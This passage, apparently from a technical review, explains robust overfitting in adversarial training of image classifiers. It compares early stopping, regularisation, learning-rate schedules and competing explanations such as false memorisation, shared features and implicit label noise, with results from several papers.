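The simplest remedy is to keep the best checkpoint, which Rice and colleagues could choose almost perfectly using 1,000 held-out training images. With a sample that small, chance can shift a measured error rate by about 1.6 points. But every epoch is tested on the same images, so most of that sampling error is shared across checkpoints, and the decline in robustness is large enough to show up clearly. Attacking the held-out images after every epoch adds only about 2% to the computation needed for training.

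Early stopping also changed how researchers saw newer algorithms. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, apparently a big improvement over plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues noticed that the public TRADES code ended training at epoch 76, one epoch after its first learning-rate cut, which is about when robust error is lowest. When they let TRADES run to the end of the longer schedule, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with the same type of network, taken at its best checkpoint, had a robust error of 42.3% under the same attack. Under a slightly stronger attack, plain training had an error of 43.2% and TRADES 45.0%. Most of the apparent improvement came from comparing TRADES near its lowest robust error with plain adversarial training after its error had risen.

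"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" (2020) concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the then-recent gains from new algorithms. That was a fair summary at the time, but some later methods beat early stopping (see below).

Stopping early lowers clean accuracy, by an amount that varies across the results of Wang and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last one raises AutoAttack accuracy by 5.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.5, which makes it an easy choice. For the smaller network on CIFAR-10, the gain is 5.2 points and the loss is 3.1. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gain is 3.1 points and the loss is 3.4, so the choice of checkpoint depends on how likely attacks are.

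Early stopping also leaves the original problem unsolved. It avoids the harm from extra epochs, but the network gets nothing out of them.

### Penalties, augmentation and a different optimiser

If the network is overfitting, the usual methods for reducing overfitting should help. Rice and colleagues tried four of them on a PreActResNet-18. ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularization discourage large weights by adding a penalty to the loss, based on the weights' absolute values (ℓ1) or their squares (ℓ2, which is much the same as weight decay). Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. For each method, they tried a range of strengths and reported the best one.

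| Method | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise | Final clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 46.7% | 46.9% | 0.2 | 18.2% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 4.4 | 15.9% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% | 8.8 | 15.7% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 2.1 | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 2.8 | 23.3% |

(The paper's main table has 55.2 as the rise for the ℓ2 penalty, which is a misprint of the final error. The difference is 8.8. An appendix has the correct difference but lists the final error as 51.4%.)

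None of the four did as well at the end of training as early stopping alone. Combining them with early stopping hardly helped, since the best checkpoints were all either within half a point of 46.7% or worse. Only extra unlabelled images brought a clear improvement.

Stronger penalties removed the decline. With enough weight on either penalty, robust error on the training and test images became almost identical, but both errors were high because the network could no longer fit the data well. A small generalisation gap therefore doesn't show that a network is robust. With mixup, robust test error kept drifting down over the run, but with a lot of noise, so part of its 2.8-point rise is probably the difference between a lucky epoch and an average one. However, its clean error was 5 points higher than with early stopping.

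More recent evidence suggests that the optimiser also matters. Yan and colleagues repeated their adversarial training runs with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in every direction. With stochastic gradient descent, robust accuracy had fallen by 4.1 points between the best and last checkpoints. With Muon it fell by only 0.2, from 43.9% to 43.7%, while clean accuracy rose from 78.0% to 85.7%. Muon's final network had higher robust and clean accuracy than the one trained with stochastic gradient descent.

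Stochastic gradient descent still produced the most robust checkpoint, though, at 45.8%. With Muon, the decline partly returned when training mixed two kinds of attack, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 (which limits the sum of all the changes to an image). The share of images that withstood every type of attack then fell by 1.4 points with Muon and 5.3 with stochastic gradient descent.

### Why do wider networks still help?

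Widening a network and training it for longer both raise its effective complexity, as Nakkiran and colleagues define it. But Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of many widths and found that the two changes affect robustness differently, which suggests that robustness doesn't depend on effective complexity alone.

At the usual width factor of 10, the network's robust error was 43.2% at its best and 51.4% at the end of training. At a width factor of 20, the widest that fit on the available hardware, the error was 41.8% at its best and 48.8% at the end. Doubling the width lowered both figures, but the wider network's error still rose by 7 points with further training and ended higher than the narrower network's best.

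Final robust error followed a double descent as width increased. It fell, then rose, then fell again beyond a width factor of about 5, although networks of that size were still far from fitting all the training images under attack. But robust performance declined during training at every width. Rice and colleagues concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena.

Lee and Chung's hard images suggest why width and training time have opposite effects on robustness. All 60 of their ResNet-18 networks failed on 5,217 training images, but only 1,559 images were left when they repeated the procedure with a much wider network, a Wide ResNet. A wider network can apparently recognise more images by features that survive an attack. Longer training doesn't change which features a network can represent. Once the network has learned the images it can recognise by these features,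 it can reduce the loss further only by fitting the rest some other way, which seems to harm its robustness on new images. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying width and training time together and tracking the same images.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can also fail much more suddenly. To save time, researchers often replace the ten attack steps with a single larger one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which cuts each training step from eleven gradient computations to two. According to *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025), interest in one-step training revived after Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 how well it could work. The same work revealed catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained this way can suddenly lose all its resistance to multi-step attacks while still withstanding the one-step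 attack.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan repeated the training, saving the weights much more often, and found that the collapse took only about 75 batches. Over one stretch of 100 batches, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the direction of the one-step attack went from closely matching that of PGD to being unrelated to it. This attack, used in training, had stopped finding harmful perturbations, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

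Even a weak multi-step attack can miss this. When Pan tested the collapsed network with three-step PGD, its accuracy appeared to rise to 86%.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on one-step perturbations with a larger radius of 16/255. Between the best and final checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 26.0% to zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 34.3% to 76.6%. On the training images, the collapsed network was at least as accurate with the perturbation as without it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain a pattern specific to each class, which the network learns to use as a hidden label. They compare this to a backdoor, where an attacker plants a trigger in the training data that makes a network give a chosen answer.

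Like catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy while clean accuracy rises, so the two are easy to confuse. Rice and colleagues distinguish them by running a stronger attack on the training images. After catastrophic overfitting, the network fails even on those images, because it learned to resist only a weak attack. In robust overfitting, the network keeps getting better at withstanding PGD on the training images and gets worse only on new ones.

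Collapse and gradual overfitting can also occur separately in one-step training. Rice and colleagues found that a step size of 10/255 eventually caused a collapse. Reducing it to 7/255 prevented the collapse, but robust error still rose gradually from 53.7% to 59.8% over 200 epochs. A run planned for 50 epochs, with a learning rate that rose and then fell to zero, ended at 53.2% robust error with no decline in performance. The researchers had to choose that length carefully, because shorter runs did worse and longer ones overfitted again.

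Averaging a network's weights also protects it better against the collapse than against robust overfitting. Pan kept a running average of the weights, and the averaged network's PGD accuracy stayed at 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed about 70% to 77% of the robustness, so minimising the training loss does almost nothing to move the network back. Pan instead resets the network to its average whenever robustness on validation images drops sharply. This works with a modified form of one-step training, but not with the plain version, in which the average eventually drifts too. When Wang and colleagues averaged the weights during ordinary PGD training, where robust overfitting occurs, the averaged network's AutoAttack accuracy still fell from 49.9% to 43.8%.

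Robust overfitting happens with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, but Mehouachi and Jabari found that catastrophic overfitting occurs mainly with ℓ∞ attacks, while one-step ℓ2 training stays stable. Their ℓ2 perturbations were also much smaller, which may partly explain the stability. An ℓ∞ perturbation that shifts all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, around 14 times their ℓ2 limit of 32/255.

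### Robustness on classes outside the training set

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that learn a fixed set of classes from scratch. Large pretrained models can behave differently. CLIP, a vision-language model, classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog", so it can handle classes it wasn't trained to recognise. In prompt tuning, developers replace the fixed words around the class name with a few trainable vectors and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Adversarial prompt tuning trains these vectors on attacked images.

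Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, tuned CLIP on some of the classes in a dataset and tested it on both those classes and the rest. On new images of the training classes, the loss under attack fell or stayed level throughout, so ordinary robust overfitting didn't appear, perhaps because the handful of vectors being tuned can't memorise much. But on the unseen classes, the loss under attack rose steadily, and the gap between it and the clean loss kept widening. Chen and colleagues call this robust generalisation overfitting and attribute it to features that defeat the attack on the training classes but are irrelevant to other classes.

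A rising loss doesn't always mean more mistakes, as the ordinary CIFAR-10 run showed, so we also need to compare accuracy. Averaged over 11 datasets, the standard method of adversarial prompt tuning had a robust accuracy of 27.4% on the training classes and 11.0% on the unseen ones. CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning but no prompt tuning scored 14.6% and 16.1%, respectively. Clean accuracy on the unseen classes was also lower with prompt tuning, at 30.1% compared with 42.2%, so the tuned prompts transferred badly even without an attack.

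Chen and colleagues' method trains a second set of prompts to pick up the misleading features and pushes the main prompt away from them. It raised robust accuracy on the unseen classes to 15.7% without lowering it on the training classes. This recovered most of the loss but left accuracy slightly below that of the model without prompt tuning.

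## Does cutting the learning rate upset the balance between trainer and attacker?

In the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy peaked just after the first learning-rate cut and then fell. Wang and colleagues argue that the cut caused the fall. They ran PGD adversarial training on a PreActResNet-18 for up to 1,000 epochs. Robust test accuracy levelled off and stayed level when they held the learning rate at 0.1, but it soon began to fall when they cut the rate, no matter which epoch they cut it at.

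They explain this as a contest. At a high learning rate, the attacker keeps fooling the network on many training images, and the trainer can't do much about it. A cut makes the trainer better at fitting fine detail and leaves the attacker as it was. (They use "balance" loosely, for a stretch of training in which robust accuracy stays level. They don't show that the two sides have reached an equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense.)

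### Robust and non-robust features

The explanation relies on a distinction that Ilyas and colleagues drew in 2019. A feature here is any number that a classifier can compute from an image. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y × f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.

It is also robust if this remains true when an attacker picks the worst image x′ within distance ε of x:

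E[ min over x′ of y × f(x′) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The outline of a cat's ears is probably robust, while a faint texture that happens to be more common in photos of cats is not. In practice, no sharp line separates the two kinds, so researchers have to choose a threshold.

According to Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary training uses both robust and non-robust features because both improve accuracy, while adversarial training keeps only the robust ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) supports this with a synthetic dataset in which the researchers chose which features would be robust. Under adversarial training, the network stopped using the non-robust features.

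In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that the main cause of adversarial examples may instead be superposition, in which a network packs more features into a representation than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. They also say that researchers have not agreed on the mechanism. Wang and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2023), who found that non-robust features do much worse than robust ones when a network learns without labels. Wang and colleagues reply that their argument only needs the features to be useful for classification, which seems fair, since it concerns a single labelled task.

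The argument also depends on attacks inserting non-robust features of the wrong class, which Wang and colleagues tested. They attacked CIFAR-10 training images with a radius of 16/255, kept the ones that the network misclassified, and relabeled each with the class the network had chosen, so a dog mistaken for a cat was now labeled "cat". Then they continued training the network on these images in the ordinary way. It then classified over 55% of clean test images correctly, even though every new label would look wrong to a person. With random labels instead, accuracy dropped to about 10%, no better than guessing. The perturbations therefore contain patterns typical of the wrong class.

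### How a cut could do harm

Early in training, the attacker can make the network answer "dog" for a cat photo from the training set by adding a faint pattern typical of dogs. To classify the altered photo correctly, the network would have to answer "cat" despite the pattern. At a high learning rate, the weight updates are too coarse for it to learn such exceptions, so it keeps misclassifying the photo.

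After the learning rate drops, smaller updates let the network bend its decision boundary around individual images. It learns to label a cat photo "cat" even when the attacker has added a dog pattern, and this ties the dog pattern to the label "cat". Robust accuracy on the training images goes up.

Suppose an attacker gets a new photo of a dog. Before the cut, the attack had to add patterns typical of another class, but after it, the attack can push the answer towards "cat" by strengthening a dog pattern already in the photo. Wang and colleagues call such patterns falsely memorised, meaning that they are non-robust features that the network could not fit robustly on the training data before the cut but can afterwards.

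An example with invented numbers shows how the network can make this mistake and still recognise ordinary photos of dogs. Suppose the network classifies a photo as "dog" whenever r + w × g is above zero, where r is the evidence from robust features, g is the strength of the dog pattern, and w is the network's weight on that pattern. In a clean photo of a dog, r is 3 and g is 1. The attacker can change r by at most 1 and g by at most 4.

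| Weight on the dog pattern | Score of the clean photo | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignored) | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.7 (tied to "cat") | 2.3 | −1.5 |
| +0.7 (tied to "dog") | 3.7 | −0.1 |

The network gets the clean photo right every time, but it withstands the attack only when it ignores the pattern. Even linking the pattern to the correct class does harm, because the attacker can replace the pattern with its opposite. So most of the damage in this example comes from relying on a fragile pattern at all, and tying it to the wrong class makes the damage worse.

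### Testing the explanation

To test whether cutting the learning rate lets the network memorise what the attacker inserts, Wang and colleagues collected attacked training images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60, then tested it on the same images from epoch 150 onwards. The network classified most of them correctly after a cut, compared with fewer than 25% without one, but its robustness on test images did not improve. This is good evidence that the cut allows memorisation, but weaker evidence about what the network memorises, since it could have learned other details of the same photos.

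In another experiment, the team started from the network at epoch 100, before the learning rate cut. They added non-robust features of varying strength to the training images and continued adversarial training for ten epochs. Stronger features led to lower robust test accuracy, and the effect was much larger with a cut than without one. As a control, they perturbed the images with random noise of the same size. They made the added features by lowering the loss on the correct label, so the features agreed with the labels. The experiment shows that non-robust features do more harm after a cut, but it doesn't test the claim that the harm comes from features paired with the wrong label.

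The remaining tests bear more directly on that claim. If an attacker can make the network label a dog as a cat by using dog patterns, then successful adversarial examples should contain fewer cat patterns as robust overfitting gets worse. Wang and colleagues attacked test images at various points after the cut, kept the ones that the network misclassified, and showed them to the earlier network from epoch 60. The later the attack came in training, the less often the epoch-60 network gave the same wrong answer.

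Some of this fading may be because the two networks had become less alike, as an attack designed for one network works less well on another. But the fading was much weaker with the team's own training method (see below), so time alone doesn't explain it. In the relabelling experiment, however, training on attacked images from epoch 1,000 also gave over 55% clean accuracy, so those images still contained plenty of patterns from the wrong class. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the relabelling experiment used training images and twice the attack radius.

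The explanation also predicts which mistakes will become more common. If the attacker often made the network label training cats as "dog" before the cut, the network will later memorise many dog patterns as "cat" and should mislabel more test dogs as "cat". For every ordered pair of classes A and B, Wang and colleagues compared the rate of A-to-B errors on attacked training images before the cut with the later change in B-to-A errors on attacked test images. The correlation between the two grew steadily after the cut, but there was almost none without a cut.

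The confusion matrix, which counts how often the network mistakes each class for each other class, should therefore become more symmetric. The team measured its asymmetry as the spectral norm of the difference between the matrix and its mirror image. This norm is zero if, for every pair of classes, the network mistakes A for B as often as B for A. The asymmetry fell from at least 350 before the cut to at most 150 by around epoch 200.

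These two results are one piece of evidence. Before the cut, the errors on training and test images followed nearly the same pattern across classes. If the test errors then become symmetric for any reason, B-to-A errors will tend to grow most where A-to-B errors used to dominate, which produces the correlation. A lower learning rate could make the errors symmetric without any false memorisation. Large updates can leave a network temporarily biased towards some classes, and smaller updates would reduce that bias. The team's own method showed no strong correlation either, but it also used a much smaller cut, so that result can't rule out this explanation.

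### Bigger cuts and stronger attacks

Wang and colleagues next varied the size of the cut, dividing the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 (no cut) to 20. The decline in robust accuracy grew steadily with the factor. For networks with averaged weights, AutoAttack accuracy fell between the best and final checkpoints by 0.2 points with a factor of 1.5, 3.4 points with a factor of 4, and 6.1 points with the usual factor of 10.

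The team also kept the training schedule fixed and strengthened the attack from none, which is ordinary training, to 25 steps with a radius of 20/255. Robust overfitting got worse up to a radius of about 10/255 and then eased. Earlier work had suggested that stronger attacks would always make it worse.

The contest between trainer and attacker could explain both halves of the curve. A weak attack inserts few misleading, non-robust features, so the network has little to memorise. A very strong attack makes the training images so hard that the network can't memorise them even after the learning-rate cut. Overfitting is worst in between, where the attack inserts many of these features and the network is just able to fit them.

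It is well established that robust overfitting gets worse as the attack radius grows from small to moderate. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) also found that robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, from 2/255 up to 10/255. It is less clear that the problem eases at still larger radii. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) report that robust accuracy fell from its peak by 5.3 points with a radius of 8/255, 4.6 points with 12/255 and 3.2 points with 16/255. But the peak was much lower at the larger radii. As a share of the peak, the losses were about 11%, 12% and 10%, which shows no clear trend. The drop in points may be smaller partly because a network facing a very strong attack has less robustness to lose.

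### Is the cut really the cause?

If a sudden cut upset the balance, a gentler schedule ought to help. Rice and colleagues had already tried several on a PreActResNet-18:

- a staircase, which lowered the rate from 0.1 by 0.01 every 50 epochs, for 500 epochs
- a straight line from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
- a cosine curve from 0.1 down to zero over 200 epochs
- a cycle, in which the rate rose from zero to 0.2 over the first 80 epochs and then fell back to zero by epoch 200

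Robust overfitting occurred with all of these schedules, and none produced a best checkpoint as good as the sudden cut's. The cyclic schedule was a partial exception to the overfitting, because its best checkpoint came near the end of the run. But overfitting still eventually stopped the network from improving, and stretching the cycle to 300 epochs made both the best and the final network worse.

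Wang and colleagues repeated training with the cosine and linear schedules and saw severe overfitting after about epoch 130. By then, the learning rate has fallen to about 0.027 under the cosine schedule and about 0.046 under the linear one. They also reran their tests of fading features, paired errors and symmetry, and got much the same results. They conclude that the rate only has to become small enough, whether it falls suddenly or gradually. This is reasonable, but it changes the claim. The overfitting is now attributed to a low learning rate, and the sudden change that upset the balance in the original explanation is no longer needed. The experiment with different cut sizes can't separate the two explanations, because a bigger cut also leaves a lower rate.

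Runs with a constant learning rate can separate the effect of cutting the rate from the effect of a low rate. Rice and colleagues suggest that their SVHN runs overfitted before any cut because the starting rate of 0.01 was already below the threshold for overfitting. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* reports robust overfitting at a constant 0.01 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The ImageNet runs of Rice and colleagues also fit the idea that a low rate is enough, although they were noisy. The ℓ2 network trained at 0.1 and then 0.01, and its robustness hardly changed until the rate was cut to 0.001. The ℓ∞ network was already at 0.001 and got worse without any further cut.

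A low learning rate isn't strictly necessary for robust overfitting either. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) reports it at a constant rate of 0.1. Wang and colleagues found none at that rate, but they used different networks and applied weight decay, which Dong and colleagues did not.

Weight decay may well be the explanation. The normalisation layers in these networks cancel out the overall size of the weights that feed into them, so an update of a given size changes the network's behaviour less when the weights are large. Without weight decay the weights tend to grow, so a constant learning rate acts like a falling one. Neither team tested this explanation.

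Cutting the learning rate also has some benefit. Rice and colleagues varied the learning rate used after a cut at epoch 100 and recorded the lowest robust error in each run.

| Learning rate after the cut | Lowest robust test error |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49.3% |
| 0.03 | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 46.7% |
| 0.008 | 46.1% |
| 0.006 | 46.0% |

Moving the cut earlier, to between epochs 60 and 90, made little difference and didn't improve the peak. A larger cut gave a better peak, so keeping the rate high avoids the decline partly by giving up the improvement that comes before it.

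Ordinary training shows the same immediate benefit. When Hoffer and colleagues cut the learning rate after a long phase at a high one, validation error dropped sharply. The two kinds of training differ only in what happens next, and the theory of false memorisation explains this difference well. A clean photo of a dog contains dog patterns, so a network that fits its fine detail learns links that mostly hold for other clean photos of dogs. Fitting the fine detail of an attacked photo teaches the network a false link, because it learns to associate patterns from some other class with dogs.

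The cut is best described as an accelerator, rather than the underlying cause or a necessary trigger. It quickly brings the network to the point where it can fit attacked images that it had been getting wrong. It isn't the underlying cause, because the same cut does no such harm without an attack, and it isn't a necessary trigger, because robust accuracy can decline at a constant learning rate. The cut looks like a cause with the usual settings for CIFAR-10 because a network kept at a learning rate of 0.1 may not reach that point even in 1,000 epochs.

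### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues offer another explanation, in which the harm comes from features the network stops using. (Yisen Wang is an author of both papers.) They divide features into class-specific ones, which belong to one class, and cross-class ones, which several classes share. Cars and trucks both have wheels, for example, so wheels help to tell a car from a bird or a frog but not from a truck.

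They propose that adversarial training goes through two stages. Early on, the loss is high and the network learns both kinds of feature, because both reduce it. Later, the shared features keep the loss from falling further. A picture of a car is labelled 100% car, but wheels also raise the score for "truck", so the network can lower its training loss by relying less on wheels. It then has less evidence for "car" when an attack damages the features specific to cars.

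To measure this, they look at the network's last layer, which scores each class as a weighted sum of features. If g_j is the strength of feature j and W_ij is its weight for class i, the feature contributes g_j × W_ij to the score. For each class, they average each feature's contribution over attacked test images of that class, which gives a list with one entry per feature. Then they compare the lists for every pair of classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. The sum of the positive similarities is called class attribution similarity, or CAS. With ten classes, its maximum is 90, because each pair counts twice.

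They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three attack radii and measured CAS and robust accuracy at epoch 10, the best checkpoint and the last checkpoint.

| Attack radius | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, last | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
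| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

CAS rose until the best checkpoint and then fell by half or more. Wei and colleagues found similar falls on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with ℓ2 attacks, and in a vision transformer. With a radius of only 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, CAS hardly changed between the two checkpoints. In ordinary training, CAS measured on clean images was lower than in adversarial training and changed little late in the run. CAS dropped to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting.

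Heat maps of individual images show the same thing. For example, only the best checkpoint classified one image of a car correctly under attack. It responded to the whole car, including a wheel, while the final checkpoint responded only to the curve of the roof.

The pattern is consistent, but it doesn't show that losing shared features causes the loss of robustness. With a radius of 8/255, CAS was much lower at the end of training than at epoch 10, but the network was 5.6 points more robust. So a network can become more robust while its classes have less in common. CAS also doesn't measure whether a shared feature is robust. Wei and colleagues assume that shared features are robust because they compute CAS on attacked images, but a network that fails on half of those images must be responding to some non-robust features too.

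### A small model of shared features

Wei and colleagues support their explanation with a mathematical model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one feature. When a feature is present, its value is random with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Otherwise, its value is zero. A linear classifier gives weight w₁ to the class-specific features and w₂ to the shared ones.

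For an image of class 1, the feature that classes 1 and 2 share adds the same amount to both classes' scores, so it cancels out of the difference between them. Class 1's lead over class 2 is therefore w₁ times the image's class-specific feature plus w₂ times the feature that classes 1 and 3 share. An attack of radius ε can reduce this lead by 2ε(w₁ + w₂), by lowering the features that favour class 1 and raising those that favour class 2. The same goes for class 1's lead over class 3, except that it includes the feature shared with class 2 instead of the one shared with class 3.

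The training loss depends on the closer of the two rivals, and therefore on the smaller of two random shared features. For normally distributed values, the smaller one averages μ − σ/√π. The average lead under attack is therefore

w₁(μ − 2ε) + w₂(μ − σ/√π − 2ε).

Training maximizes this expression while a penalty keeps the weights small. Once ε exceeds (μ − σ/√π)/2, the second bracket is negative and the best w₂ is zero. The first bracket stays positive until ε reaches μ/2. So for attack strengths between these two values, training discards the shared features and keeps the class-specific ones, even though both have the same mean.

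Wei and colleagues also prove that raising w₂ from zero to w₁ makes the true class more likely to outscore any given wrong class under attack, and they take this to show that shared features help robust classification. But the classifier is only correct if the true class outscores both wrong classes at once. When μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, training sets w₂ to zero, and the classifier withstands the attack on 66% of images using class-specific features alone. If it gives the shared features equal weight, the true class outscores any given wrong class on 71% of images but outscores both on only 57%, so discarding the shared features makes the classifier more robust in this case.

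The model also can't account for features that a network learns early and drops later, because it describes only the best weights for a given loss. It has no limited training set to overfit and no non-robust features, so it can't show which of the two explanations is better.

### Telling the two explanations apart

The explanations are compatible in principle, and Wei and colleagues expect the network to memorise training images as well as drop shared features. Several findings fit both. For example, softer labels, which spread some probability over other classes, reduce robust overfitting. Wei and colleagues think this happens because such labels no longer penalise the network for using shared features, while Wang and colleagues think the labels correct the false links. The attack-strength curve doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. Wei and colleagues attribute its falling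 half to the network learning fewer shared features to begin with when the attack is very strong, and the CAS figures are consistent with this.

The two explanations do predict increases in different mistakes. If a network stops using wheels, it should confuse cars more often with birds and frogs, which have none, but there is no reason for it to confuse them more often with trucks. False memorisation predicts more mistakes between classes that the attacker was already making the network confuse during training, but in the opposite direction. The paired errors that Wang and colleagues found fit the second prediction, although a general drift towards symmetry could also produce them. Wei and colleagues don't report how errors between particular classes changed.

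They also differ on what starts the decline. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a learning rate low enough for memorisation, while Wei and colleagues attribute it to a training loss low enough for shared features to become a burden, however the network got there. Cutting the learning rate also lowers the training loss, so most experiments can't distinguish the two explanations. The decline at a constant rate of 0.1 fits Wei and colleagues' explanation more easily, unless growing weights had already reduced the effective learning rate.

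The final network still recognises nearly all of the test images that lose their robustness, provided they are not attacked. Lee and Chung conclude from this that the network keeps the features it needs and also memorises noise, which the attacker can then exploit. The evidence favours memorisation but does not settle the question, because a network that ignores wheels may still recognise an unattacked car by its roof.

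Their experiment with hard training images provides stronger evidence, as these images made the later decline worse. Memorisation predicts this directly, because a network has to memorise hard images. The theory of shared features could explain it only by adding that hard images make the network drop those features faster. A more direct test would be to stop a network from dropping its shared features after the learning rate is cut, without changing the labels, and see whether its robustness still declines.

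## Do adversarial examples carry misleading labels that the network then memorises?

When an attack adds dog patterns to a photo of a cat, the training label stays "cat". Wang and colleagues focused on the patterns, but the label may also be part of the problem. Chengyu Dong and colleagues argue that the attack slightly changes what the image shows, so a label that was right for the clean photo is partly wrong for the altered one. This mismatch, called implicit label noise, arises even though nobody mislabelled anything. Robust overfitting would then resemble the harm wrong labels do in ordinary training, where test error can rise for a while as the network fits them.

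### How an attack can make a label wrong

In this argument, an image's true label is a set of probabilities. Suppose 90% of careful observers would call a blurry photo a cat and 10% would call it a dog, and an attack changes the split to 80% and 20%. The total variation distance between the two splits, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 10 percentage points. If the labels of many such images still follow the old split, at least 10% of those labels must be wrong.

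Chengyu Dong and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Write D′ for the training set after the attack and p_e(D′) for the share of its labels that are wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ,

p_e(D′) ≥ (ε/2) × (1 − q) × σ_m/L − (ε²/4) × σ_M − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ).

- ε is the perturbation radius.
- q is the data quality, meaning the average true probability of the given label on the clean images. It equals 1 if no image is ambiguous.
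- L is the fastest rate at which the true-class probability can change as the image changes.
- σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability within distance ε of an image (formally, the extreme eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives).
- N is the number of training images, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For 50,000 images and a δ of 5%, the last term is about 0.6 percentage points.

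The attack moves the image in the direction that lowers the true-class probability fastest, so the probability falls by about ε times its slope, less a correction for curvature. The slope can't be zero at an ambiguous image, because an image with true-class probability f lies at least (1 − f)/L from the nearest image that certainly belongs to the class, and the slope grows over that distance at a rate of at least σ_m. More ambiguous images and larger attack radii therefore produce more label noise, at least until the curvature correction, which grows as ε², outweighs the increase.

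The theorem assumes that the clean labels contain no errors and that the attacker takes a single step using the true probabilities, which no real attacker knows. It also assumes that σ_m is above zero, so the true-class probability must curve upwards in every direction around the image. This is hard to reconcile with the proof, which compares the image with one whose class is certain. At that second image, the probability is at its maximum and can't curve upwards.

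A second theorem replaces the true probabilities with those predicted by an adversarially trained network. Its bound subtracts a term for the network's errors, and this term also grows with ε, so the bound can easily drop below zero and give no information.

Even where its assumptions hold, the first bound can't prove much noise. The slope lies between −L and L, so it can change by at most 2L across a range of width 2ε. That limits σ_m to L/ε and the first term to (1 − q)/2. If the given labels have an average true probability of 95%, the bound can prove no more than 2.5% noise. Ordinary training showed no double descent below about that level. The actual noise may be higher, so the theorem is more useful as a precise statement of the idea than as an estimate for CIFAR-10.

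Slightly distorting each image can add a lot of label noise, because every image contributes to it. For example, take many copies of one image whose class is certain, and suppose that an attack lowers the true probability of that class to 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining classes. If observers relabelled the attacked copies, about one in ten would get a different label. Adversarial training keeps the original label for all of them, so the set behaves as if 10% of its labels were wrong.

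The 10% shift in this example is assumed, because the bound proves nothing when q is 1. The comparison with ordinary label noise is also inexact. When 10% of labels are random, some horses are labelled "ship", but in this example each label is still the most likely one for its image. A network that fits them all therefore becomes too confident without learning the wrong class.

### Overfitting without a moving attacker

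If misleading labels cause the decline, a network should overfit attacked images even when those images aren't updated as it trains. Chengyu Dong and colleagues tested this with 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They attacked the images once, using a network they had already trained adversarially, and kept the original labels. Then they trained a new Wide ResNet on the attacked images in the ordinary way for 1,000 epochs.

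With a large radius, such as 16/255, test error fell, rose markedly and later fell again. The network didn't overfit on the same images without an attack, or with Gaussian noise, even at a size of 80/255, which the team chose to make the test error comparable.

This is good evidence that robust overfitting can occur without an attack that adapts to the network during training. The perturbations were fixed, and the learning rate stayed at 0.0001 with the Adam optimiser. The Gaussian control also rules out the possibility that any large disturbance of the images would cause the overfitting. But adversarial perturbations differ from random noise in two ways. They may change an image's true class probabilities, and they add patterns typical of other classes. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so it is unclear whether the harm comes from labels that have become less accurate or from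 false links between patterns and classes. The small training set and large perturbation radius also make the experiment less like a normal training run.

The same team varied the perturbation radius and the data quality in adversarial training itself, again with 5,000 images. The rise in robust error faded at small radii, as the bound suggests it would, but most other explanations of robust overfitting also predict this.

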